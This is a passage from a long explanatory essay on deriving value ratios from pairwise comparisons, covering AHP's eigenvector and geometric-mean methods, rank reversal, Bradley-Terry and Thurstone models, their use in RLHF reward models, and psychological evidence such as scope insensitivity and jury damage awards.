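The xⱼ terms add up to zero, which leaves n·xₖ = Σⱼ ln aₖⱼ. Item k's position is therefore the average of the logarithms in its row. Exponentiating that average gives the row's geometric mean, so the row geometric means are the least-squares solution. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance on the logarithmic scale, no other list of values makes the judge's answers more probable.

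The geometric mean also doesn't depend on the direction of the question. If the member says how many times *less* valuable each report is, every entry turns into its reciprocal, and so does every geometric mean, so inverting the means gives the original values. With four or more items, the eigenvector can give different values for the two directions. Williams and Crawford also ran simulations in which they added random errors to known scales of 5, 7 and 10 items. The two methods performed almost equally well with small errors, but the geometric mean came closer to the true scale with large ones.

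Saaty replied that the eigenvector captures indirect comparisons. If A is better than B and B is better than C, that is two-step evidence for A over C. Squaring the matrix adds up all the two-step routes, higher powers add up longer ones, and the average over all lengths approaches the eigenvector. Saaty claimed that no other method qualifies when judges are inconsistent. But least squares also uses indirect evidence, and in practice the two lists are usually close. In one of Williams and Crawford's examples, a buyer compared five cars for status, and the top car got a weight of 0.524 from the eigenvector and 0.531 from the geometric mean. The better reason to prefer least squares is that it comes with a model of the judge's errors and is easy to extend when some answers are missing.

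### Missing answers

A full matrix for the 15 research documents would need 105 answers, but Gavin Leech gave only 36. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Jonas Moss treats each answer as one observation in a linear regression:

log answer = log value of i − log value of j + noise

The reference item's logarithm is 0, and the regression estimates the other 14 logarithms. Each item's position is the average of the positions its comparisons imply, however many it has.

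This works only if the comparisons link all the items. Suppose a judge compares A with B, and compares two other reports, D and E, but makes no comparisons across the two pairs. Doubling the values of both D and E would fit the answers equally well, so the answers don't determine how D and E relate to A and B. If one draws a graph with a dot for each item and a line for each comparison, the graph must be "connected", meaning that there is a path between any two dots. According to *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026), the best-fitting list is unique exactly when the graph is connected, and the same is true when the eigenvector method fills in the missing answers.

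*The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves a result that helps to explain the fit. Take every set of comparisons that is just large enough to connect all the items, work out the values that each set implies, and take the geometric mean over all the sets. The result is the least-squares solution, even for incomplete data. The three reports have three such sets. With C as the reference item,

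- A/B and B/C give A = 6 and B = 2;
- A/B and A/C give A = 4 and B = 4/3;
- B/C and A/C give A = 4 and B = 2.

The geometric mean is 4.58 for A (the cube root of 6 × 4 × 4) and 1.75 for B (the cube root of 2 × 4/3 × 2). These are the ratios the matrix gave.

The graph of comparisons must be connected, but some connected graphs give much more accurate values than others. In Moss's regression, the estimated standard deviation of the noise is about 0.9 in natural logarithms for most of the six researchers, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.5. Suppose that the errors are independent. If a judge compares 15 documents in a chain, each with the next, the errors of all 14 answers accumulate in the ratio of the first document to the last, which is typically off by a factor of about 29. Comparing one document with each of the others also takes 14 questions, but the ratio between any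 two of those others is typically off by a factor of about 3.6. Making all 105 possible comparisons reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.4.

Incomplete data can also produce counter-intuitive rankings when judges say only which item in a pair is better, not by how much. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and weighting methods* (2015) reports that least squares on logarithms sometimes gave such rankings even when the judges' preferences contained no cycles.

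### Inconsistency and doubt

The regression also measures inconsistency. A residual is the gap between the logarithm of an answer and the logarithm of the fitted ratio. Williams and Crawford add up the squared residuals and divide by the number of surplus answers, which is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for a full matrix. For the three reports, each residual has size 0.135 and there is one surplus answer, so the square root of the result, the standard deviation, is 0.23. A typical answer is therefore off by a factor of about 1.26, although one surplus answer is very little evidence. This figure is easier to interpret than a consistency ratio, and it doesn't depend on an average over random matrices.

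A few outlying answers can distort the measure of a researcher's consistency. Leech looked much less consistent than the other researchers until Moss removed four outliers. Moss therefore recommends robust regression, which gives outliers less influence.

Saaty and Moss disagree about what judges should do about their contradictions. Saaty would show the judge the answer that differs most from the fit and ask for a new one, though he admits that better consistency need not bring the weights closer to the truth. Moss advises judges not to strive for consistency. A judge who calculates an answer from earlier ones adds no new evidence, and the small residuals that result will make the analyst think the values are more certain than they are. A sensible compromise is to keep the original answers for estimating the noise and let judges revise them afterwards.

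Judges are usually more certain of some answers than others. If they give a range for each ratio, the analyst can convert each range into a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale and divide that answer's residual by it before squaring. An answer with twice the standard deviation then counts a quarter as much. If the committee member is twice as unsure about the comparison of A with C as about the other two, the fitted ratios change from 2.62, 1.75 and 4.58 to 2.80, 1.87 and 5.24. Moss doubts that the ranges are worth the extra effort, since the scatter of the answers already gives some idea of the uncertainty.

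Regression can also combine judgments from several people. Moss's model assumes that each judge's own values vary around a shared set, and that the judge's answers vary around what those values imply. This separates disagreement between judges from inconsistency within one judge.

### A scale that stops at nine

Some of the family's inconsistency came from the scale. On size, the family rated house A 6 times as good as B, and B 4 times as good as C. A consistent answer for A against C would have been 24, but the scale stops at 9, and the family said 8. Even an answer of 9 would have given a consistency ratio of 0.093, just under Saaty's limit.

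Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that a fixed scale severely restricts the weights a judge can express. They also doubt that words such as "strong" correspond to the same numbers for every person and topic. They propose "balanced" scales, which space the resulting weights evenly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, list the numbers for both kinds of scale. The table also gives the share the better item would get if there were only two items.

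| Verbal answer | Saaty's number | Share | Balanced number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| (between) | 2 | 67% | 1.22 | 55% |
| Slightly more | 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 60% |
| (between) | 4 | 80% | 1.86 | 65% |
| Strongly more | 5 | 83% | 2.33 | 70% |
| (between) | 6 | 86% | 3 | 75% |
| Very strongly more | 7 | 88% | 4 | 80% |
| (between) | 8 | 89% | 5.67 | 85% |
| Extremely more | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |

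On Saaty's scale, raising a ratio from 1 to 2 increases the preferred item's share of the pair's total value by 17 percentage points, while raising it from 8 to 9 increases that share by only about one.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice between the eigenvector and the geometric mean. Suppose the committee member had answered in words, which Saaty's scale converts to 3, 2 and 4. The balanced scale converts the same words to 1.5, 1.22 and 1.86. The contradiction almost disappears, because 1.5 times 1.22 is 1.83, which is close to 1.86. But A's author gets about $40,800 instead of $56,250, and C's author gets about $22,100 instead of $12,290. We can't tell from the words alone which division the member would endorse.

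Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite their earlier experiment, in which the balanced scale made answers more accurate and more consistent. In their 1997 study, 407 people chose between jobs they were considering, and weighted their own criteria using AHP and four other methods. For 69% of them, all five methods put the same job first. The weights still differed between methods, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute to people choosing their answers from a limited set of numbers, whether or not the method required it.

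Saaty defended the scale in two ways. In tests against 25 other scales, on problems that included some with known answers, it came closest to the truth on the whole. He also argued that items that differ too much for one scale can be split into groups, with the largest item of one group serving as the smallest item of the next. Two groups linked this way cover a factor of 81, so a ratio of 100, like the one Leech gave for *Superintelligence*, would need three groups, and errors accumulate at each link.

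The cap is easy to remove, because neither the geometric mean nor the regression requires one. Judges can then give any positive number, as the six researchers did, but they have to decide for themselves what a large number means.

### Weights that contradict the judge

Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick found a different problem, which remains even when judges choose their own numbers. In an example from *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, a judge compares four options, here called P, Q, R and S. The judge says that R is 5 times as good as S and that P is 4 times as good as R, so the gap between R and S is larger. But the eigenvector gives ratios of 3.39 for R to S and 3.83 for P to R, which makes the gap between P and R larger instead. The consistency ratio is 0.05, which is acceptable under Saaty's rule.

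The reversal was avoidable despite the inconsistency, since weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 would keep all six of the judge's ratios in their original order. Bana e Costa and Vansnick regard such avoidable reversals as a serious weakness of AHP, and point out that the problem affects any method that doesn't check the order explicitly. The row geometric means also reverse the order here, with ratios of 3.37 and 3.89.

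How much this reversal matters depends on what the judge's numbers measure. The order-preserving weights fit the numbers less well than the geometric means do, with a sum of squared residuals about a third larger. The residuals also suggest that this judge's typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.5, while the disputed answers of 5 and 4 differ by a factor of only 1.25. If the numbers are noisy measurements of real ratios, the reversal is well within the judge's typical error. But if people report differences and the numbers only show which gaps feel larger, the order is the most trustworthy part of the data and the analyst should keep it.

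Another of their examples is more damaging to the consistency ratio. The judge's preference for P over R is stronger than the preference for Q over S, and the preference for R over S is stronger than the preference for P over Q. Any list of values that respects both statements must satisfy

P/R > Q/S and R/S > P/Q

Multiplying the left-hand sides gives P/S, and so does multiplying the right-hand sides. P/S can't be greater than itself, so no such list exists. Yet the consistency ratio for this judge's answers is only 0.03, lower than in the example where an order-preserving list exists.

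### What does "more important" mean?

Asking how many times more important price is than commuting time leaves out the amounts. A buyer might reasonably think a difference of $100,000 matters more than ten minutes a day, and that an hour a day matters more than $1,000. James Dyer argued in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) that AHP's rankings are arbitrary because the method assumes people can weight the criteria without considering the options.

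To fix this, Salo and Hämäläinen propose asking about differences between options. For example, the analyst could ask how many times as valuable it would be to move from the most expensive house to the cheapest as to move from the longest commute to the shortest. The answer is a ratio of two differences, so it needs no true zero. They show that with questions like this, AHP becomes a version of multiattribute value theory, a standard method that adds up scores on several criteria. It is unclear how far people already think of such differences when they answer Saaty's question, but some experiments that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite suggest they may not. People who assigned weights directly failed to adjust them properly when the range of the options changed, and did better when the question described the move from worst to best.

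Saaty defends AHP by arguing that it takes the options into account at a later step. If three houses cost almost the same, each gets a weight of about a third on price, and price then has almost no effect on the ranking, however important the family said it was. Saaty compares this to choosing among fruit that is all red, where redness can't help.

This is a fair answer to the simplest version of the objection. But each option's weight on a criterion is a share of a total, so the criterion's own weight has to reflect how much that total is worth. The total depends on which options are on the list, so the family can't know it when it compares price with commuting time in general.

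### A copy that changes the winner

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear gave an example of what can go wrong, using three equally important criteria and three options, here called X, Y and Z. All the ratios are perfectly consistent. X is a ninth as good as Y on the first criterion, 9 times as good on the second and 8/9 as good on the third. Y wins narrowly. They then added a fourth option, an exact copy of Y.

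| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three options** | | | | |
| X | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.45 |
| Y | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | **0.47** |
| Z | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.08 |
| **With a copy of Y** | | | | |
| X | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | **0.37** |
| Y | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| Copy of Y | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.06 |

X now wins, although no judgment has changed. Because Y is strong on the first criterion, its copy raises the total there from 11 to 20, but raises the total on the second only from 11 to 12. A unit of the first criterion therefore loses almost half its influence, while a unit of the second loses very little. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces such reversals to the link between these totals and the criterion weights. Multiplying the weights of the three criteria by 20/11, 12/11 and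 27/18 would cancel the effect and put Y ahead of X by the same ratio as before.

Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that such reversals are not necessarily undesirable, as *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) recounts. Copies can make a good quality less scarce. This is sometimes true of research, where a second proof of a theorem is worth less because the first exists. But a judge who thinks so would rate Y lower against X than before, whereas in Belton and Gear's example the winner changes even though the ratios stay the same. Replying to Dyer in 1990, Patrick Harker and Vargas objected that multiattribute methods can reverse rankings too. Those methods seem to avoid the problem when each criterion's weight refers to a fixed move from worst to best.

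AHP's defenders also added an "ideal mode", which divides the values on each criterion by the best option's value instead of by the total. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, say that it preserves rank. It passes Belton and Gear's test, because adding a copy of Y leaves the best value on every criterion unchanged. But rank is guaranteed to be preserved only if the analyst keeps dividing by the old best values when a better option is added. Suppose the new option is twice as good as Y on the first criterion and as poor as Z on the other two. If the analyst now divides by the new option's value on the first criterion, Y's overall value falls from 0.70 to 0.54 and X's only from 0.67 to 0.65, so X overtakes Y even though the new option ranks third.

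Multiplying across criteria instead of adding avoids the problem in this example. The overall ratio of X to Y is then the geometric mean of 1/9, 9 and 8/9, or about 0.96, whatever else is on the list. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) report that multiplicative methods avoid most such irregularities. But an option with almost no value on one criterion gets almost no value overall, which would be unfair to a report that is brilliant mathematics but useless to policymakers.

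When a funder asks for ratios between whole reports, there is only one list of values, and dividing them all by the same total doesn't change their ratios. Adding or removing a report can still change the fitted ratios between the others if the judge is inconsistent, because the judge's comparisons with that report are also evidence about the others. When Saaty dropped the Soviet Union from a comparison of national wealth, the fitted ratio of the United States to Japan fell from about 3.5 to 2.7.

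## Can value ratios be recovered from simple choices?

Least squares and the eigenvector method both start from ratios, which many people find hard to give. It is easier to say only which of two reports is better. One such choice doesn't show the size of the gap, but a pattern of choices might, because people often waver when two reports are close in value and rarely when they are far apart. If a committee member prefers A to B nine times out of ten, and B to C only six times out of ten, the gap between A and B is presumably larger. Two statistical models use this idea to estimate the sizes of the gaps. One of them produces ratios, but they are ratios of odds, and the choices alone can't show whether they are also ratios of value.

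### Thurstone's noisy judge

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities with no obvious physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the observation that people contradict themselves when they compare the same two specimens again. In his model, the excellence a judge sees in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever specimen looks better at the time. Over many occasions, the perceived values of a specimen form a bell curve around its usual value. The standard deviation of this curve, σ, is the noise.

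The less two curves overlap, the more often the better specimen wins. Its share of the choices therefore reveals the distance between the two usual values, S_A and S_B:

S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B)

Here x is the share of choices that A wins, expressed in standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%). The correlation r accounts for fluctuations that affect both specimens at once, such as a generous mood that makes a judge see more merit in each. In the simplest case, all items have the same noise and r is 0. An item that wins 76% of the time is then one σ above its rival, one that wins 90% is 1.8σ above, and one that wins 99% is 3.3σ above. The analyst picks one item to serve as the zero, so the result is an interval scale.

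Thurstone shows in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that when the noise is unequal, judges can notice two differences equally often even though one is larger. Suppose judges differ 1.5 times as much about specimen B as about A, and 1.5 times as much about C as about B. If B is better than A by one standard deviation of the judgments of A, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of the judgments of B, judges will prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for weights that look alike, but an unlikely one for English compositions. Research reports seem at least as varied as compositions.

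### Strengths and odds

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive number, its strength s, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate chess players in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Dividing the chance of winning by the chance of losing gives the odds, which equal the ratio of the strengths:

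P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) = s_i / s_j

If A beats B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and A's strength is 9 times B's. The strength ratios always multiply, so if the odds are 3 to 1 for C over D and 2 to 1 for D over E, they are 6 to 1 for C over E.

With u as the natural logarithm of s, the same model takes its logistic form,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(u_i − u_j)])

so that only the difference between two positions matters. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, 1 gives 73%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. Thurstone's model has the same structure with a slightly different curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well.

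To estimate the strengths, analysts look for the ones that make the observed choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, they maximise

Σ w_ij · ln[s_i / (s_i + s_j)]

over all the pairs in both directions. Setting the derivative with respect to u_i to zero gives a simple condition for the best fit, which is that the model must predict exactly as many wins for each item as the item actually had.

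Suppose the foundation collects 30 choices for each pair of reports.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 21 | 23 | 44 | 4 |
| B | 9 | – | 21 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 9 | – | 16 | 1 |

The observed odds are 2.3 for A over B and 2.3 for B over C. Together these imply odds of 5.4 for A over C, but the observed odds are only 3.3. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reconcile these results. With those strengths, we would expect A to beat B 20 times, B to beat C 20 times and A to beat C 24 times, which gives the observed totals of 44, 30 and 16 wins.

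### Odds are not value

A strength ratio measures how reliably people can tell two items apart, which depends on the noise as well as on the value. Splitting the $90,000 in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 would give A's author about $51,400. If the judges had read more carefully and halved their noise, every difference in u would double and all the odds would be squared. The strengths would become 16, 4 and 1, and A's author would get about $68,600 for the same report. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that one can absorb the size of the noise into the values, so the model has no separate estimate of it.

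Hamilton and colleagues collect several kinds of noise that lead to exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and these give the strengths different meanings. Let v be an item's true value and b the size of the noise. If the noise is added to the value and has a suitable distribution, then

s = exp(v/b)

and the odds depend on the difference between two values. With b at 1, odds of 9 mean that A is worth 2.2 more than B, which could be 102.2 against 100 or 3.2 against 1. If the noise multiplies the value instead, then

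s = v^(1/b)

and odds of 9 mean that A is 9 times as valuable as B if b is 1, 3 times if b is 1/2, and 81 times if b is 2. All these cases predict the same choices, so collecting more choices can't settle which one is right.

A strength ratio is therefore a value ratio only if the noise is multiplicative, has the same size for every pair, and has b equal to exactly 1. When b is 1, the typical error in comparing two items is a factor of 6, whereas the six effective altruism researchers' ratio judgments were typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If their choices were as noisy as their ratio judgments, b would be about 1/2 and strength ratios would be roughly the squares of value ratios. Taking square roots would turn strengths of 4, 2 and 1 into values of 2, 1.4 and 1, and A's author would get $40,800. But the choices alone don't provide the noise estimate needed for this correction, which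 here came from asking people for ratios.

### Where choices mislead

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a text. One only fixes an obvious spelling error, while the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

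Thurstone's correlation r helps to explain this. Two texts that differ by one word share almost all their noise, because any mood or taste that affects a judge's view of one also affects the other. If both texts have the same noise σ and r is 0.99, the better text will be chosen 99% of the time when the gap in value is only a third of σ, compared with 3.3σ when r is 0. The full law could account for the spelling error if the analyst knew r for that pair. But Thurstone saw that the problem is insoluble if each pair can have a different correlation, since every pair then adds an unknown.

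Judges who always make the same choice pose a different problem. Gavin Leech, for example, would presumably choose the book *Superintelligence* over the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda every time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the book's strength increases, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for finite estimates: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A judge who follows a fixed ranking violates this condition, so their choices reveal only the order of the items.

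Analysts can keep the strengths finite by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to stabilise estimates from small numbers of comparisons, with schools where teachers judge pupils' work in pairs as an intended application. This is sensible for ranking, but it doesn't recover the missing ratio. A crude version adds half a win to each side. Ten wins out of ten then give odds of 21, and thirty out of thirty give odds of 61, even though the judge's opinion is the same.

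Measuring a frequency also requires repeated comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe a public arena where people vote between answers from two language models. It collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A committee member who judges each pair of reports once provides no frequency for any pair. If every report is compared with many others, the analyst can still estimate strengths from the results against shared opponents, but only by assuming that the noise is the same across all comparisons.

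Foundations could instead ask many people once each, but the frequency of each choice would then measure disagreement between people. Suppose six of ten members are certain that report A is worth ten times as much as report B, and the other four are certain of the reverse. A wins 60% of the choices and gets 1.5 times B's strength. The result might be the same if all ten found the reports nearly equal and picked almost at random. If all ten think A is very slightly better and choose it, A's strength is infinite relative to B's.

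Thurstone acknowledged that moving from one judge to a group needs an extra assumption, and considered it safe if prejudice has not "split in some curious way" the group being studied. Thurstone later pooled people's choices, with each person judging only once, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. Prejudice seems likely to split groups on that subject. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the types of judge in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more items, because binary choices can't do it. Fang and colleagues report an exception for groups with two types of judge. If the judges compare every pair of at least five items, the exact choice probabilities almost always determine the item strengths for both types. A funder, however, would have only rough estimates of those probabilities.

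### Similar options and cycles

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from his choice axiom, the principle that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. It follows that the chance of choosing an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of all the items in the set. When the set has two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

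The standard objection to Luce's axiom imagines a traveller who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. A blue bus then starts running on the same route. The axiom implies that the traveller should now use each option a third of the time, but it is much more plausible that they still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses.

Similar options are also a problem when judges compare only two at a time. Suppose judges are evenly split between reports A and B, and someone corrects a typo in A. Judges prefer the corrected version to the original 99% of the time. If the odds multiplied as value ratios do, the corrected version would also beat B 99% of the time. But the typo hardly affects the comparison with B, so about half the judges will still choose B.

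Some patterns of choice don't fit any list of strengths. A member might prefer A to B because it is more rigorous, B to C because it is more important, and C to A because it is clearer. If each of these preferences wins 90% of the time, all three reports have the same number of wins, so the fitted model gives them equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair. Fang and colleagues explain that each of the 105 pairs of research documents has its own choice probability, but the model has only 14 free numbers to fit them. Pooling members' choices can also create a cycle when no individual has one. If three members rank the reports ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

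### Asking how much better

A graded comparison is a compromise between a binary choice and a ratio judgment. The judge says which item is better and how much better, perhaps on a scale from "slightly" to "much". The verbal version of Saaty's questions is an example. In a typical statistical model, the judge says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds some threshold, and the analyst estimates both the threshold and the items' positions. Fang and colleagues describe a family of models that includes binary choices, ties, grades and answers that can be any number. If that number is the logarithm of a ratio and the errors are normally distributed, the model is the regression that Jonas Moss fitted to the six researchers' answers.

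Grades solve some of the problems with choices. Someone who would always choose the corrected text and the accurate medical advice can still call the first "slightly better" and the second "much better". But a report worth 10 times as much as another and one worth 1,000 times as much may both be "much better", and two judges may use the phrase for very different gaps. Assigning numbers to the grades again raises the problem of choosing between Saaty's scale and the balanced one.

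One could also ask people to compare gaps, for example whether A's lead over B is greater than C's lead over D. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine values on an interval scale, so a ratio between whole reports would still need a zero. They try to infer the rankings from how quickly people choose, since faster choices often go with stronger preferences. They compare speeds only within similar groups, such as one person's answers, because some people are always quick. They tested this with simulated response times. With real people, speed may have the same weakness as frequency, because an obvious spelling error is also quick to spot.

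### The same formula in AI training

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. If x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses, the scores r determine the probability that a person prefers y₁:

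P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))])

The reward is thus the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength. For each recorded choice, training tries to reduce the loss

−ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

which is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.11 when the chosen response is 2.2 ahead. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the most common way to train a reward model. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

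A response usually appears in only one comparison, so fitting each choice separately would push the gap in reward between the two responses towards infinity. Neural networks partly avoid this because they tend to give similar responses similar scores, which also lets a reward model score responses that nobody has compared. In simulations with known values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry training recovered some information about the sizes of gaps, though less than their own method did.

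Rewards have no true zero, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that such scores give no reliable threshold for deciding whether a response is good enough. Pooling choices from people who disagree is also a problem, because the reward model can act as a hidden rule for weighing their preferences against one another (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

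A reward model that only has to find the best of several responses to one prompt needs only the right order, so Sun and colleagues argue that the sizes of the gaps often don't matter. But training changes a language model's answers to many prompts at once, and may improve some while making others worse. Averaging the reward then means comparing a corrected spelling error with a corrected medical error, and people's choices may have given both the same weight. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only binary choices can always find the model people would prefer overall.

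## Do comparisons give more reliable judgments than absolute scores?

Binary choices leave out how much better one item is, but they could still be more useful than absolute scores if people make fewer errors when choosing. Ratio judgments could be better than scores for a different reason, because they supply a reference item that a lone score lacks. These two claims need separate evidence because a ratio judgment, unlike a choice, requires a number, and people may favor round numbers or be reluctant to use large ones. Most experiments have tested choices against scores. The evidence about ratios is less direct, and much of it comes from studies in which people named amounts of money.

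### What people miss when they see one item

Economists who want to put a price on nature often ask people in surveys how much they would pay to protect it. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that 2,000 birds die this way each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports that the groups would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 for nets over the ponds, so people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

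This is called scope insensitivity, and it also occurs when people value other things. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. Kahneman and colleagues think people asked about the birds picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and put a price on their feeling about that bird. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) similarly found that people who valued things by feeling cared whether there was something or nothing, but hardly cared how much. People who calculated were more sensitive to the amount.

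Someone who sees only one version of the question also has little idea whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, about $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, about $27 against $19. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but the number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary to compare. Both groups gave absolute scores, in dollars, so the experiment shows that seeing two items together can change how much people think they are worth, even when they aren't asked to choose between them.

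The same thing happened when Kahneman and colleagues asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages, the extra money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment. In one case a faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, and in the other a company had committed fraud. Among people who judged only one case, the median award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud, or 2.5 times as much. Among people who judged both, the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud, or a fifth as much.

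Changing the question to a choice can have a similar effect. In Kahneman and Ritov (1994), *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, some people said how much they would pay to address each problem on a list, and others chose which of two projects to keep. Seven pairs matched an environmental problem with a public health problem. Of the people who would pay different amounts for the two, 41% would pay more for the health project, but 66% of the choices favoured it. When both problems came from the same category, payments and choices gave similar results. This suggests the method matters most for mixed lists, such as one that contains both a theorem and a vaccine trial.

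These reversals don't prove that the comparative answers are correct. Kahneman and colleagues prefer comparative answers because the judge has considered more, but only when the context is broad and impartially chosen. An organiser who pairs an environmental project with a sick child will get a different answer from one who pairs it with a new car park.

Comparison also does not guarantee that people weigh quantities properly. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, each person judged population declines of different sizes in several species. People now responded to the size of the decline, but as if they were adding it to the appeal of the species. They should multiply the two if the value of a rescue is the number of animals times the value of each animal. A committee member who adds instead will give too small a ratio between a project that helps a million people and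 one that helps a thousand.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a more encouraging result in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the highest price they would pay for each product. The number had nothing to do with the products, but it had a large effect on the prices the students stated.

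| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Keyboard divided by trackball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 |
| Highest fifth of students | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 |

Students with high numbers offered more than three times as much for both products, but the ratio between the two prices hardly changed. The paper calls this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an irrelevant number, or anchor, can set the overall level of someone's valuations while their relative valuations stay orderly.

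The students gave two absolute prices, and dividing one average by the other cancels any factor that multiplied both. This is promising for anyone who wants to ask for ratios, but the students never judged a ratio directly. A question that asks for a ratio can have its own anchor. In Veit's experiment with grey papers, people gave larger ratios when the instructions included a larger example. Such an anchor would distort the ratio itself, so division would not remove it.

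### Jurors who agree about everything except the money

The best evidence on open-ended numbers comes from Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*. They wrote 28 short accounts of personal injury cases in which a company had already lost, and recruited 899 people eligible for jury service to read 10 cases each. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it should be punished, both on 7-point scales. A third group named punitive damages in dollars. All three groups gave absolute scores, so the experiment compares bounded scales with an unbounded one and doesn't test choices or ratio judgments.

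One measure of agreement is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between cases, rather than from differences between people or from noise. If everyone gave the same answer about each case, this share would be 100%.

| Answer | As given | After taking logarithms | After ranking each person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | – | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | – | 58% |
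| Dollars | 6% | 42% | 51% |

The people who named dollar amounts seem to disagree about almost everything, until one takes logarithms. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by comparing the task to the version of Stevens's magnitude estimation that has no standard. Nobody gives jurors a standard case and tells them that it deserves $1 million, so each juror has to invent a unit. Suppose that a juror's award for a case is

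award = m · v · e

where v is the severity that people in general see in the case, m is the juror's personal multiplier and e is an error that differs from case to case. One juror might award $100,000 and $300,000 in two cases, and another $10 million and $30 million. They agree exactly about the ratio, but the first juror's awards are a hundredth of the second's. When someone adds up the variation in dollars, the few jurors with a huge m account for most of it.

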